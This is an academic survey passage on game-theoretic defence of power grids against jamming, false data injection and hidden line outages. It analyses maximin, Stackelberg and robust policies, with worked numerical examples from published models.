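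For a single quantity, φ is positive if the defender can move the system with less control effort than the attacker, and negative if the attacker can move it with less. Both sides receive the same measurement in this model, so it helps whichever side can make better use of it. When φ is negative, the operator would do better not to take the measurement, even if taking it used no resources. This conclusion would not carry over to an attacker with an independent source of information.

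### Jamming as a game over power

A radio message is more likely to arrive if the sensor transmits with more power, and less likely if a jammer does. In Li and colleagues' model, this probability depends on the ratio p/(ω + σ²), where p is the sensor's power, ω the jammer's and σ² the background noise. With their parameters, a sensor at power 1 loses 8% of its messages when nobody jams and 39% against a jammer at power 3. If the sensor also raises its power to 3, the loss rate falls to 13%.

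If energy were free, both sides would simply use full power all the time. Li and colleagues limit it in two ways. In the first version, each side divides a fixed amount of energy over a fixed number of stages before the game begins. There may be no equilibrium without randomising, and each side would benefit from choosing after the other. In the second version, a Markov game, energy has a price and the stage cost is

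P + δₛp − δₐω,

where δₛ and δₐ are the prices of the sensor's and the jammer's energy.

This keeps the game zero-sum by counting the jammer's expenses as a gain for the sensor, which is the assumption He objected to. The sensor's equilibrium policy limits only the net sum, so a jammer who does not mind the expense can cause a larger estimation error than the value of the game suggests.

Even without a jammer, the sensor's best policy depends on how long the control centre has gone without a message. With power levels from 0 to 5, the sensor stays silent right after a successful delivery. It uses power 1 if the last arrival was one or two stages ago, power 2 after three stages and full power from four onwards, because each further loss adds more error than the last. If half of all messages fail and the discount factor is 0.9, a loss right after an arrival adds 3.4 to the discounted total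 of squared errors, nearly three times its immediate effect. After four losses in a row, one more adds about 40.

*Stochastic Game in Remote Estimation under DoS Attacks* (Ding, Dey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a similar pattern holds when the sensor and jammer both adapt. Their game is zero-sum and discounted, with infinitely many states and a continuous range of powers. From some state onwards, neither side's equilibrium power falls as the time since a message last arrived grows. If each side has only two power levels and the pattern holds from the first state, each switches from low to high at a threshold, and they randomise in at most one state. In an example with two unmanned ground vehicles, the sensor switches to high power after one lost message and the jammer after four.

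The theorem requires the damage to keep growing by at least a fixed factor above 1 with each lost message. Squared error grows this way when the process is unstable, but load shedding cannot because a grid has a finite load. The proof therefore does not cover an attacker who cares about blackouts rather than estimation errors, though the pattern might still hold.

Ding and colleagues also require ℓA² < 1, where ℓ is the loss rate with the jammer at full power and the sensor at its lowest. When x has several components, A is replaced by its eigenvalue of largest magnitude. Their vehicle example barely meets this condition, with ℓA² = 0.98. A weaker condition, γℓA² < 1, is enough to keep the discounted total finite, but it doesn't keep the expected error bounded. With γ = 0.96, A = 1.2 and ℓ = 0.7, the discounted total is finite although the expected error grows by about 0.8% per stage indefinitely.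 An operator who wants the error to stay bounded therefore needs ℓA² < 1. Li and colleagues give a different condition, an arrival rate above 1/A², which is too weak when A² is greater than 2.

In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the error grows exponentially when the jammer's penalty for using energy is very small. The small penalty alone cannot explain this. If both sides have a maximum power of 3, a sensor at full power loses at most 13% of its messages, far below the 69% at which the average error becomes infinite. For the error to grow this way, the jammer would also need a much higher power limit, or the sensor would have to make poor choices.

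### Jammers that recharge

The jammer in *Harvest and Jam* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a battery that recharges from sunlight or radio waves, so a defender cannot count on outlasting it as they could a jammer with a fixed energy budget. The state now includes the battery level, the current rate of charging, the quality of the radio channels and the time since each sensor's last successful message. The jammer maximises the long-run average error.

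Even with recharging, the jammer is short of energy. In the simulations, it collects about 1.4 units per stage on average, while jamming both sensors at full power would take 4. It therefore has to decide when to save energy and which sensor to jam. Other things being equal, the best power to use against a sensor never decreases as the time since its last received message grows.

On test cases based on a 4-bus grid and a modified PJM five-bus grid, the optimal jamming policy produces an average error of 11.38. A simple rule that always directs as much jamming as possible at the sensor that has been silent longest produces 10.93, or 96% of that, and random jamming produces 9.60. These figures come from a model in which each lost message adds a constant amount to the error. In a second model, the process is slightly stable, so the error would stay bounded even under permanent jamming. Neither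 grid model therefore shows the explosive growth in Li and colleagues' example.

Zhong and colleagues solve a decision problem with one player, the jammer, since the sensors always transmit at the same power. The jammer therefore has no reason to randomise. If the sensors could adapt, they might save energy for moments when the jammer's battery is low, and the jammer would have to become less predictable. Zhong and colleagues leave that Markov game to future work.

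### False frequency readings

A blocked message makes the estimate of the grid's state less certain, but a false one can make the controller adjust the grid in the wrong direction. Law and colleagues study this in automatic generation control, the system that adjusts power plants every few seconds to keep the frequency steady and the power flows between regions on schedule. An attacker who falsifies the frequency readings can make the real frequency fall until relays disconnect customers.

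Law and colleagues' Markov game has two states, one in which the grid sheds no load and one in which it sheds some. In each stage, the controller reads 20 samples from one of two meters, and the attacker falsifies half or all of them. The operator has time to run only one of two detection algorithms. By their formulas, the algorithms have the following chances of detecting the attack.

| | Half the samples false | All samples false |
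|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Algorithm 2 | 40% | Almost 100% |

If the algorithm raises an alarm, the operator cleans the meter, which stays clean for a while. For each pair of choices, Law and colleagues simulated a two-region grid, measured how much load it shed and counted how often it moved between the two states. The stage costs and transition probabilities therefore come from a physical model, but the detection rates are still assumed.

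The published matrices are small enough to solve by hand. With one reading every two seconds, the best policies in the load-shedding state don't depend on the discount factor. The attacker falsifies everything, the operator runs algorithm 2, and the grid sheds 645 megawatts on average while in that state.

With one reading per second, the policies become mixed unless the discount factor γ is low. For γ = 0.9, the operator runs algorithm 1 about 22% of the time in either state, and about a third of the time the attacker falsifies only half the samples. Falsifying half the samples does less immediate damage, but algorithm 2 is more likely to miss it, so the meter stays under the attacker's control for longer.

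Faster readings reduce the amount of load shed much more than a better choice of algorithm does. Under the equilibrium policies for γ = 0.9, they cut the long-run average from 511 megawatts to 302, although the grid spends slightly more of its time shedding load. If the operator with the slower readings ran algorithm 1 instead of 2 against a fully false set, the load shed in that state would rise only from 645 megawatts to 664.

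The exact mixing probabilities are less reliable. Each matrix comes from a 30-minute simulation, and one transition probability is based on nine observed transitions, six of which led to load shedding. If only five had, the operator's best probability of running algorithm 1 before any load shedding would be 31% instead of 22%. The two states also show only whether the grid is shedding load. What happens next also depends on which meters are compromised, because after cleaning, one meter stays safe for 4 stages and the other for 20.

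Law, Alpcan and Palaniswami (2015) again combined risk assessment and game theory in the journal article *Security games for risk minimization in automatic generation control*. Evidence from hardware comes from *Modeling and mitigating impact of false data injection attacks*, which does not use a game. It presents algorithms that detect false data in generation control and estimate which sensor links are affected, with experiments on a physical 16-bus test bed and simulations of a 37-bus grid.

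### False damping signals

Generators in distant parts of a large grid can swing against each other, sending power back and forth between regions. Wide-area damping control suppresses these oscillations by sending control signals to selected generators over long communication links. In the game by Liu and colleagues, the attacker spoofs some of these links, and the control centre has the resources to encrypt only some of the signals.

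The physical part of the cost depends on how quickly the targeted oscillation dies away. The oscillation's amplitude is proportional to e^(σt), where σ is the real part of its eigenvalue in the grid model. If σ = −0.3 per second, the amplitude halves every 2.3 seconds. At −0.05, it takes about 14 seconds to halve, and at +0.05 it doubles in the same time.

Including σ in the cost ties the value of each link to the grid's actual dynamics, unlike the interdependence matrix, whose entries are assumptions. However, a cost proportional to σ would assign the same harm to a change from −0.15 to −0.05 as to one from −0.05 to +0.05. The first makes an oscillation last longer, whereas the second makes it grow until equipment trips or something else limits it. To reflect this difference, the cost would have to rise steeply near σ = 0.

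Liu and colleagues compute the policies with minimax Q-learning, a method that learns from simulated play, and report that they converge within 3,000 iterations.

### Hidden line outages

False data can also hide physical damage. In *Moving-Target Defense Against Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids via Game Theory*, Lakshminarayana, Belmega and Poor explain why the usual checks miss an attacker who disconnects a line and uses false data to hide it. The state estimator compares the measurements with the values its model of the grid predicts and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. If the false data fit the model perfectly, they set off the alarm no more often than ordinary noise does.

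To make the data fit, the attacker has to know the reactance of the missing line and of the lines along another path between its two ends. Together these lines form a loop. Reactance affects how much power flows through a line, and some grids have devices that can change it. If the operator changes the reactance of at least one line in every loop, the attacker's knowledge is out of date. A connected grid with N buses and L lines needs at least L − N + 1 such devices, which is only two for the five-bus grid with six lines. Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest changing the settings every hour. New measurements arrive every few seconds, so an attack based on the old settings would soon show up.

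Changing the reactances makes electricity more expensive, because the operator had previously set them to minimise the cost of generation. The operator must therefore decide which lines are worth protecting at a given moment. The A/B game shows how the cost of protection affects this decision. Suppose A and B are now power lines whose hidden loss costs 10 and 4, and protecting either one costs 3. The operator's best policy is to protect A with probability 0.6 and otherwise do nothing, for an expected cost of 5.8, compared with 6 for always protecting both. This policy never protects B, although the attacker hits it 70% of the time.

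The game has a single stage, so each round starts from an intact grid. Lakshminarayana and colleagues solve it by repeated play with an algorithm called exponential weights. Each player starts with equal weights on all actions, picks actions at random according to the weights, and raises the weight of those that turn out well. The players need to see only their own results, not the whole cost table. The distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. At one round per hour, 10,000 rounds would take more than a year, so an operator would have to run the learning in a simulation.

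### A control game inside a Markov game

The models so far either simplify the controller or keep the state of the network very small. *Game-theoretic methods for robustness, security, and resilience of cyberphysical control systems* (Zhu and Başar, 2015) instead connects two games. The outer game is a Markov game in which an attacker and a defender influence the condition of the computers and links. In the inner game, a controller works against the worst disturbance to the physical process, given that condition. The value of the inner game measures how harmful each condition is in the outer game.

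A small example shows how the two fit together. Let x be the present deviation, u the controller's correction and w the disturbance. The controller minimises, and the disturbance maximises,

(x + u + w)² + u² − 4w²,

where the last term keeps the disturbance from being unlimited. If the control link works, the best correction is u = −4x/7, and the value is 4x²/7. If the link is blocked, u has to be zero, and the value rises to 4x²/3. For a deviation of 3, the costs are 5.14 and 12. The outer game can use these two numbers as its stage costs, so the difference of 6.86 is what the lost link costs in that stage.

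This works well if the controller settles the physical process quickly compared with the time between attacks or repairs. Otherwise, the deviation left over from one condition affects the cost of the next, and the Markov game's state has to include x, which can take any value.

*A Moving-Horizon Hybrid Stochastic Game for Secure Control of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), by Miao, Zhu, Pajic and Pappas, addresses this harder case. The game is "hybrid" because its state has a continuous physical part and a discrete cyber part, which records what the attack detector has reported. At each stage, the defender chooses one combination of controller, estimator and detector from a finite list. A combination with a more sensitive detector may catch more attacks but control the grid less efficiently when there is no attack.

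An exact solution would need a value for every possible physical state, so Miao and colleagues use an approximate form of value iteration for a game of limited length. They prove that the result is an upper bound on the game's value, which is useful to a defender who minimises cost because the true value cannot be worse. For longer operation, they solve a short game from the current state, use only its first decision, and solve again at the next stage with the new state. This sacrifices some performance but makes the calculation fast enough to keep up with the system.

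## What does a maximin policy guarantee, and against which attackers?

In a finite, discounted zero-sum Markov game, a maximin policy gives an operator who minimises expected damage an upper limit on that damage, equal to the value of the game. The operator can plan around this limit without knowing who the attacker is. The limit holds only under certain conditions, which exclude some attackers and some kinds of harm.

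### The guarantee

Let the defender play the maximin policy from Shapley's equation. For every starting state s and every policy the model allows the attacker,

expected value of [c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ v(s).

The maximin guarantee holds even if the attacker remembers every earlier stage, changes tactics without warning and knows the defender's full policy, including its probabilities. It assumes that the attacker does not know which action the defender has drawn for the current stage.

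The guarantee follows from the same inequality as Shapley's theorem. At each stage t the defender plays the best mixture for the table of state sₜ, so whatever has happened before, no attack can push the expected value of cₜ + γv(sₜ₊₁) above v(sₜ). Summing this inequality over the discounted stages shows that the expected discounted total is at most the value v of the starting state.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker's aims, skill or beliefs, and from any point in the game. In the two-state example with links A and B, an operator who finds the grid disturbed after a run of bad luck still faces an expected cost of at most 13.91 from then on.

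Secrecy matters because the inequality at each stage holds only on average over the defender's draw. An attacker who sees the draw can hit whichever link is unprotected. Against the maximin policy, he would raise the expected total, starting in the calm state N, from 10.73 to 30.8. A defender who knew about the leak would do better to always protect A, which gives an expected total of 22.66.

An operator can test any other stationary policy in the same way. Once the policy is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process. The policy's exploitability is the highest cost the attacker can then cause, minus the value of the game. It is 11.93 for always protecting A and zero for the maximin policy. A Markov decision process with discounting always has a best policy that depends only on the current state, so the attacker gains nothing by using the history of play against a fixed stationary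 defence.

### Attackers who play badly

The maximin policy does not take advantage of a weak opponent. Suppose an opponent in the two-state game always attacks link B. The maximin mixture makes both links equally rewarding to attack, so this opponent still causes an expected loss of 10.73. A defender who always protected B would stop every attack and lose nothing.

However, that defender would be taking a large risk, because the expected total loss would be 47.97 if the attacker noticed and switched to A for good. Relying on the attacker's habit even occasionally also carries some risk. If the defender follows the maximin policy nine times in ten and otherwise protects B, the expected loss against an attacker who always hits B falls by 14%, to 9.25, but against one who always hits A it rises to 13.09, which is 22% above the value of the game.

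In some games a defender can take such risks without exceeding the original guarantee, by risking no more than the damage already avoided through the attacker's weaker choices. In the five-bus game with no future stages, an attack on pair 3 does $760 of damage, $34.50 less than the value, so the defender could risk an extra $34.50 later. The defender can't do this in the two-state game, because neither attack does less damage than the value.

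### Learning the attacker's habits

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy limits the defender's cost however the attacker plays, although it is the defender's best reply only if the attacker plays well. Hao and colleagues' claim that the policy is a rational defence only if the attacker also plays his equilibrium policy is therefore too strong. They are right that a defender may be able to do better against a real attacker, who may lack the knowledge or computing power to find an equilibrium.

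Their adaptive Markov strategy tries to identify such an attacker during the game:

1. Play the maximin policy for a number of rounds and count how often the attacker uses each action in each state.
2. If the frequencies are close to his equilibrium policy, continue.
3. If not, play a randomly chosen policy for one period, estimate his policy again, and switch to the best reply if it is better by a clear margin.
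4. Compare the frequencies in each period with those in the last. If they have shifted too far, go back to step 1.

The periods grow longer and the tolerances shrink as the game goes on. Hao and colleagues sketch proofs that, with probability 1, the defender eventually plays a best reply to an attacker with a stationary policy, and the two sides eventually reach an equilibrium if both use the algorithm.

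The adaptive strategy was tested on a network with one generator and four buses, using a two-state game from earlier work by Law, Alpcan and Palaniswami. The attacker chooses between two false voltage signals, and the defender between two thresholds for raising an alarm. Over 5,000 rounds, the adaptive strategy did about as well as the equilibrium policy against an attacker playing the equilibrium strategy, and better against three simpler attackers. The size of the improvement varied widely. Against an attacker who always used the first signal, the plotted load shedding ranges from about 1.2 to 2.6 megawatts, which leaves room for a large reduction. Against one who always used the second, load shedding stayed between 2.40 and 2.65 megawatts under both policies, so the reduction was at most about a tenth. Hao, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *An adaptive Markov strategy for defending smart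 grid false data injection*, report much less load shedding than under the equilibrium policy on standard test grids of several sizes.

Learning takes time and can make results worse at first. The estimate settled only after about 1,500 rounds against an attacker who chose at random. Hao and colleagues expect this to take minutes when hundreds of messages pass each second, but doubt that the method suits rarer attacks. In a game with hourly stages, 1,500 rounds would take about two months.

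An attacker who fakes a habit is a more serious problem, and neither proof covers him. In the two-state game, he could hit B until the defender starts to protect only B. He loses nothing by pretending while the defender is still playing the maximin policy, because hitting B does as much damage as his equilibrium policy would. If he then switches to A in the calm state and the defender takes ten stages to notice, the expected total from that point is 33.1, three times the value. Hao and colleagues test an attacker who switches from one fixed habit to another at a set time, halfway through, and the defender adapts. But a deceiver would switch when the defender is most exposed.

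### Sophisticated but predictable

Sanjab and Saad ask how much a defender could gain from knowing how attackers tend to reason. Their model comes from cognitive hierarchy theory, in which people assume that others think less deeply than they do. A level-0 attacker picks one of the six lines in the five-bus grid at random. A level-1 attacker can see the power flows and attacks line 1, which carries the most power. A level-2 attacker can calculate the true cost of losing each line and attacks line 3, whose loss has the highest cost. All three ignore the possibility that the defender has predicted their choice.

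The equilibrium policy loses $110,240 against attackers at each level. A defender who knows the attacker's level does best by protecting line 1 against a level 1 attacker and line 3 against the others.

| Attacker | Line he hits | Loss under the best reply | Saving over the equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Any, at random | $109,340 | 1% |
| Level 1 | Line 1 | $38,830 | 65% |
| Level 2 | Line 3 | $38,590 | 65% |

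Sanjab and Saad then suppose that the defender knows only how common each level is. They report savings of 78% when each level is half as common as the one below it, 67% when all three are equally common, and 55% when each is five times as common as the one below. They conclude that the gain shrinks as attackers become more capable. Their payoff table does not support the reported savings. Protecting the better of lines 1 and 3 saves about 14%, 13% and 48% in the three cases, so the gain is largest when most attackers are at level 2. A level-2 attacker knows the grid well but always hits the same line, so he is as easy to stop as a level-1 attacker. The random attacker knows nothing, but his behavior gives the defender almost no pattern to exploit.

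If the defender gambles on protecting line 1 and the attacker hits line 3, the loss is $142,300, which is 29% more than under the equilibrium policy.

Many operators would protect the busiest parts of the grid without solving a game. *Power Grid Defense Against Malicious Cascading Failure* (Shakarian, Lei and Lindelauf, 2014) compares a maximin policy with a simple rule of this kind, which protects the nodes that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between power sources and consumers. The comparison uses a model of Italy's 380-kilovolt network with 310 nodes and 361 lines. The attacker disables up to six nodes and the defender protects up to six. Damage is the number of the 96 consumer nodes left without a connection to a power source after any cascade.

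The two defences did about equally well against an attacker playing his equilibrium mixture. This test was unlikely to show a difference between them because, as in the A/B game, all the defences that the maximin policy uses give the defender the same expected payoff against an equilibrium attacker.

The difference appeared when the attacker responded to the simple rule itself and cut off 15.6 more nodes on average. Shakarian and colleagues suggest that this attacker found nodes that carry little traffic but cause a lot of damage when they fail. They call the difference significant, but they report p-values as high as 0.29, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Their attacker also uses a step-by-step search that may miss the best reply, in which case the true gap would be larger. A defence may therefore look as good as the maximin policy in simulation only because it wasn't tested against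 an attacker who responds to it.

### Attackers with other aims

The proof of the guarantee uses only the defender's costs, so the guarantee still holds when the attacker wants a ransom, tries to save effort or cares less about the future. In those cases, though, the maximin policy may guard against attacks that the attacker would never choose.

An operator who knows the attacker's aims may do better by committing to a policy first and letting the attacker observe it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower. Police at Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals have used such games to plan patrols, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011).

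In the single-stage A/B game, the attacker for whom hitting A takes effort worth 2 is indifferent between the links when the defender protects A with probability p = 4/7 (about 0.571), and prefers B when p is higher. Above 4/7, the defender's loss is 4p, so the defender does best to choose p only slightly above 4/7.

| Probability of protecting A | Loss if he hits B | Loss if he hits A | Effort needed to deter him from A |
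|---|---|---|---|
| 0.714 (maximin) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2.60 | 3.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.58 | 2.32 | 4.20 | 1.88 |

Committing to p = 0.60 lowers the defender's loss by 16% if the estimate of the attacker's effort is right. It remains the better choice as long as the effort of hitting A is more than 1.60. If that effort is actually 1.50, the attacker hits A and the defender loses 4.00.

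At p = 4/7, the defender loses 2.29 if the attacker chooses B and 4.29 if the attacker chooses A. The usual definition of the best commitment assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 there is a single best commitment, and if it involves randomising, the follower has another equally good reply that hurts the leader. The leader can move slightly away from the tie with little loss, but a follower who makes small mistakes may still choose the harmful reply. Zero-sum games are an exception, because two replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

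In a zero-sum game, the leader also gains nothing by committing to a policy, because the maximin, Nash and Stackelberg solutions are then the same, as Korzhyk and colleagues note. In games that are not zero-sum, committing never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Korzhyk and colleagues also show that in a large class of security games, the best commitment is an equilibrium policy even if the attacker cannot observe it, so an operator who is unsure whether the attacker is watching can use the same policy in either case. This equivalence can fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once, a common assumption in grid models.

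Committing can multiply the leader's payoff by any factor, even in a game that effectively has one stage, as an example in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) shows. Linear programming finds the best commitment quickly when there is only one stage. For games with several stages, the paper proves that finding the best stationary commitment is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Computing a maximin policy avoids this difficulty and requires no estimate of what the attacker wants.

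When there are several attackers, how they interact also matters. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) models a grid operator that commits first, followed by attackers who play a game among themselves and whose interests may conflict. The operator can be worse off for not knowing what the attackers do. If a maximin policy is calculated for a single attacker who controls all their actions, its guarantee holds whether or not they cooperate, but the policy will be too cautious if they interfere with each other.

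Bahmani, Paul and colleagues show in *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* that when two players differ enough in patience, as measured by their discount factors, optimal strategies may need both memory and randomisation. The operator's maximin policy still limits the operator's loss, discounted at the operator's own rate, but a policy designed for an impatient attacker might do better.

### Wrong numbers

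The guarantee applies to the game the operator has solved, which will differ from the real grid. Let ε_c be the largest error in any stage cost, and let ε_P be the largest error in any row of transition probabilities, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, ε_P = 0.05 means the model puts at most 5% of the probability in any row on the wrong next states. The span of v is its highest value minus its lowest across the states.

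If the model's tables and the true tables both use the computed values v, matching entries differ by at most ε_c in stage cost and by at most γε_P times the span of v in discounted expected future cost. The second bound holds because moving a share ε_P of the probability from one state to another changes the average of v by at most ε_P times its span. The values of the tables therefore differ by at most the sum of these two bounds.

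The true game also has different future costs. If e is the largest error in the value of any state, replacing the computed future costs with the true ones changes the tables' values by at most γe. Therefore

e ≤ ε_c + γε_P × span(v) + γe,

and solving for e gives

e ≤ (ε_c + γε_P × span(v)) / (1 − γ).

In the two-state game the span is 3.18, so with γ = 0.9, ε_c = 0.2 and ε_P = 0.05, the bound is (0.2 + 0.143)/0.1 = 3.43. The same argument applies when the defender's policy is held fixed, so an operator who plays the computed policy on the real grid has an expected cost of at most 10.73 + 3.43 = 14.16 from the calm state.

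Suppose all the errors go against the operator. Every lost link costs 0.2 more than in the model, and every chance of a disturbance is 0.05 higher. The true value from N is then 13.20, which is 2.47 more than the model's value. The errors affect the policy much less. It protects A with probability 0.678 in a disturbance, when 0.674 would be best. An attacker who exploits this difference can raise the cost only to 13.28, 0.6% above the true value.

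The bound becomes much looser if the game includes a catastrophe. If a blackout state is 1,000 worse than the best state, an error of 0.001 in the probability of reaching it can change the value by 9. Operators have few records of blackouts, so their estimates of this probability are also likely to be the poorest.

The defender can choose the policy that does best when the parameters take their worst values within a given range, instead of adding a margin afterwards. Engineers call this a robust game. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) describes such uncertainty sets as a common way to handle estimated probabilities. With the ranges above, the worst case is the one just calculated, so a robust policy guarantees 13.20, compared with 14.16 from the general bound.

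A margin of this kind does not cover actions missing from the model. If the attacker in the two-state game can hit both links in the same stage, one of them is always unprotected. He then does as much damage as an attacker who sees the defender's draw, and the defender's loss under the maximin policy is 30.8. Both ε_c and ε_P could still be zero, because they compare only the actions that the model includes.

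### The average cost and the chance of a blackout

Two attackers can cause the same expected cost but pose very different risks. Under the maximin policy in the two-state game, an attacker who always hits A and one who always hits B both cause an expected total cost of 10.73. Suppose that losing A during a disturbance, which has a cost of 10, blacks out part of a city. Over 24 stages starting from N, the attacker who always hits A has a 78% chance of causing at least one such blackout, while the one who always hits B has no chance of causing one.

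The guarantee implies a weak limit on bad outcomes. Since costs are never negative, the chance that the discounted total reaches x is at most v(s)/x. For example, the chance of a total of 50 or more is at most 21%. But a few blackouts late in the game add little to a discounted total, so this limit barely constrains the chance of a blackout.

An operator who wants fewer blackouts has to accept a higher average cost. The next table varies only how often the defender protects A in a disturbance; the chances in the calm state stay equal.

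| Probability of protecting A in a disturbance | Highest expected total from N | Chance of a blackout within 24 stages if the attacker always hits A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.678 (maximin) | 10.73 | 78% |
| 0.90 | 14.38 | 37% |
| 1 | 16.45 | 0% |

Ruling out this kind of blackout raises the highest expected total by 53%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the cost of 10 already reflects how much the operator wants to avoid a blackout. If 10 is too low, the simplest remedy is to raise it.

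A risk-sensitive game changes the objective instead. The defender minimises the expected value of e^(θ × cost), where a larger θ gives more weight to large losses. In the single-stage A/B game, the probability of protecting A becomes

p = (e^(10θ) − 1) / (e^(10θ) − 1 + e^(4θ) − 1).

As θ approaches zero, p approaches the usual 5/7. It is 0.78 at θ = 0.1 and 0.96 at θ = 0.5. As θ increases from near zero to these two values, the chance that an attack on A succeeds falls from 29% to 22% to 4%, while the highest expected loss rises from 2.86 to 3.11 to 3.83. Over many stages, discounting makes later costs smaller, which weakens the effect of θ, and the best policy generally depends on the stage as well as the state.

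Other methods set limits that the grid should not exceed, whatever the average cost. In *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) first calculate the cheapest way to run the grid, then search for the worst attack on its generators, and then train a controller to respond with batteries. The controller has to keep costs down and bring voltages and line flows back within their limits, and the objective penalises the largest violation anywhere on the grid. Once trained, it responds in 0.21 milliseconds. The defender acts after seeing the attack, so it does not need to randomise. The search covers only attacks on generators that have batteries beside them, up to a fixed total intensity, so here too the protection applies only to attacks within the model.

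Grover and colleagues study another danger, in which something overrides the player's decision. Wind may push a drone to the right when its controller has told it to go up. On a grid, blocking or falsifying an operator's command could have the same effect. The usual models either give such events a small probability, which can hide how fragile a decision is, or assume that an opponent can cause them at will, which can needlessly rule out efficient policies. Grover and colleagues instead find the smallest number of overrides that would push a strategy's chance of success below a required level. They call this number the breaking point.

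The number of overrides needed to break a strategy can be measured as an average or a worst case. In one example from Grover and colleagues, the strategy must reach its goal with a probability above 0.4. A single override cannot break it, so the worst-case number is two. But an adversary who uses the second override only some of the time can break it with an average of 1.1. Grover and colleagues consider the average suitable when disturbances are frequent, but warn that it can hide rare cases in which very few disturbances are enough to break the strategy.

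By this measure, always protecting A in a disturbance is a fragile way to prevent a blackout. The policy reduces the risk to zero if the equipment carries out every order, but a single override when A is attacked loses the link. A second, independent safeguard would raise the number of overrides needed to two, without changing the expected cost in a model that leaves out overrides. Grover and colleagues define the measure for games in which only one player moves in each state, so applying it to a maximin policy in a game like A/B, where both sides choose at once, would require extending their theory.

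## What changes when the future is not discounted?

Discounting gives later outages less weight than earlier ones, but customers who lose power next year suffer just as much as customers who lose it now. An operator who will run the same grid for decades may therefore care more about the average loss per stage over that time. Switching to the average changes almost nothing in some grid games, but it can make every stationary policy worthless in games with irreversible moves.

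### How far ahead a discount factor looks

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a discounted total carries as much weight as that many undiscounted stages. This number, the effective horizon, is 10 stages for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In the five-bus game by Guo and colleagues, a stage lasts an hour and γ is 0.3, so the horizon is about 1.4 hours. An operator with hourly stages who discounted future losses at 5% a year would need γ = 0.9999944, which gives a horizon of about 20 years. Stages beyond the horizon still count; with γ = 0.9, those after the tenth carry 35% of the weight.

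Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average cost per stage, which makes results for different discount factors comparable. The long-run average cost instead weights the stages equally, dividing the total cost of the first T stages by T as T grows without bound.

This average may never converge. Suppose an attacker alternates between attacking and pausing, for periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on. The share of days under attack then keeps swinging between one third and two thirds. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, describe two ways to handle this. The uniform approach is to find one policy that does well over every sufficiently long horizon, even though the player doesn't know which horizon will apply. The other is to choose a single long-run measure, such as the lowest level to which the average keeps returning.

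### When the grid can always recover

In the two-state example, neither side can stop the grid from eventually returning to both the calm state N and the disturbed state D. Shapley's equation has a counterpart for such games without discounting:

g + h(s) = val [c(s, a, d) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, d) h(s′)].

Here g is the average cost per stage, the same for every starting state, and h(s) measures how much worse it is to start in s than elsewhere. Only differences in h matter, so let h(N) = 0 and h(D) = Δ. The formulas for the two tables then give

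g = 0.5 + 0.2Δ and g + Δ = 0.2Δ + (10 + 0.5Δ)(4 + 0.5Δ)/(14 + Δ).

Eliminating g leaves Δ² + 10Δ − 44 = 0, so Δ = √69 − 5, or about 3.31, and g = 1.161.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per stage, starting from N | 1.073 | 1.152 | 1.161 |
| Cost per stage, starting from D | 1.391 | 1.185 | 1.161 |
| Probability of protecting A in D | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.673 |

The starting state matters less as γ rises, because later stages count for more relative to an initial disturbance. The policy hardly changes. An operator who used the policy for γ = 0.9 would have a long-run average loss of at most 1.169 per stage, less than 1% above the optimum. Always protecting A would give a loss of 2.5.

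As in the discounted game, adding up the guarantees for the single stages cancels nearly all the terms in h. Over T stages, the defender's expected average cost is at most

1.161 + 3.31/T.

After 100 stages, the second term is only 0.03.

Hoffman and Karp proved in 1966 that both players have optimal stationary policies for the average cost in every irreducible game. A game is irreducible if, whatever fixed action each player chooses in each state, play ends up in the same set of states and keeps returning to all of them. The link model with f = 0.01, r = 0.2 and μ = 0.8 has this property, since a working link can always fail and a failed one can always recover. The five-bus game does not, because its nodes never fail or recover by themselves. If the attacker always attacks pair 1 and the defender always looks after pair 4, the other four pairs stay in their initial condition.

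Eventual recovery may not be enough in practice. If a substation takes two years to rebuild, losing it could make the spread of h very large. A large number would then replace 3.31 in the term 3.31/T, and the average over five years would depend mostly on whether the substation was lost.

The average can also hide differences an operator cares about. Suppose every policy eventually leads to a permanent blackout, one after a year and another after fifty. Both have the same long-run average cost, because a finite number of good years does not change an average over an infinite horizon. The discounted total cost and the expected time until the blackout would differ between the two policies.

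### A replacement that cannot be undone

The standard example of an irreversible decision is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. In a grid version, an operator has an old communication link that an attacker can block. Each day the operator either keeps the link or replaces it for good, while the attacker either attacks or stays quiet. Replacing the link during an attack exposes the attacker and shuts him out permanently. If the operator replaces it while the attacker is quiet, the attacker's hidden access carries over and the new link is permanently useless. The grid setting is invented, but the payoffs are those of the Big Match, written as gains to the operator, who is the defender and now maximises.

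| Payoff to the defender | Attacker attacks | Attacker lies quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the link | 0 today, and the game continues | 1 today, and the game continues |
| Replace the link | 1 today and forever | 0 today and forever |

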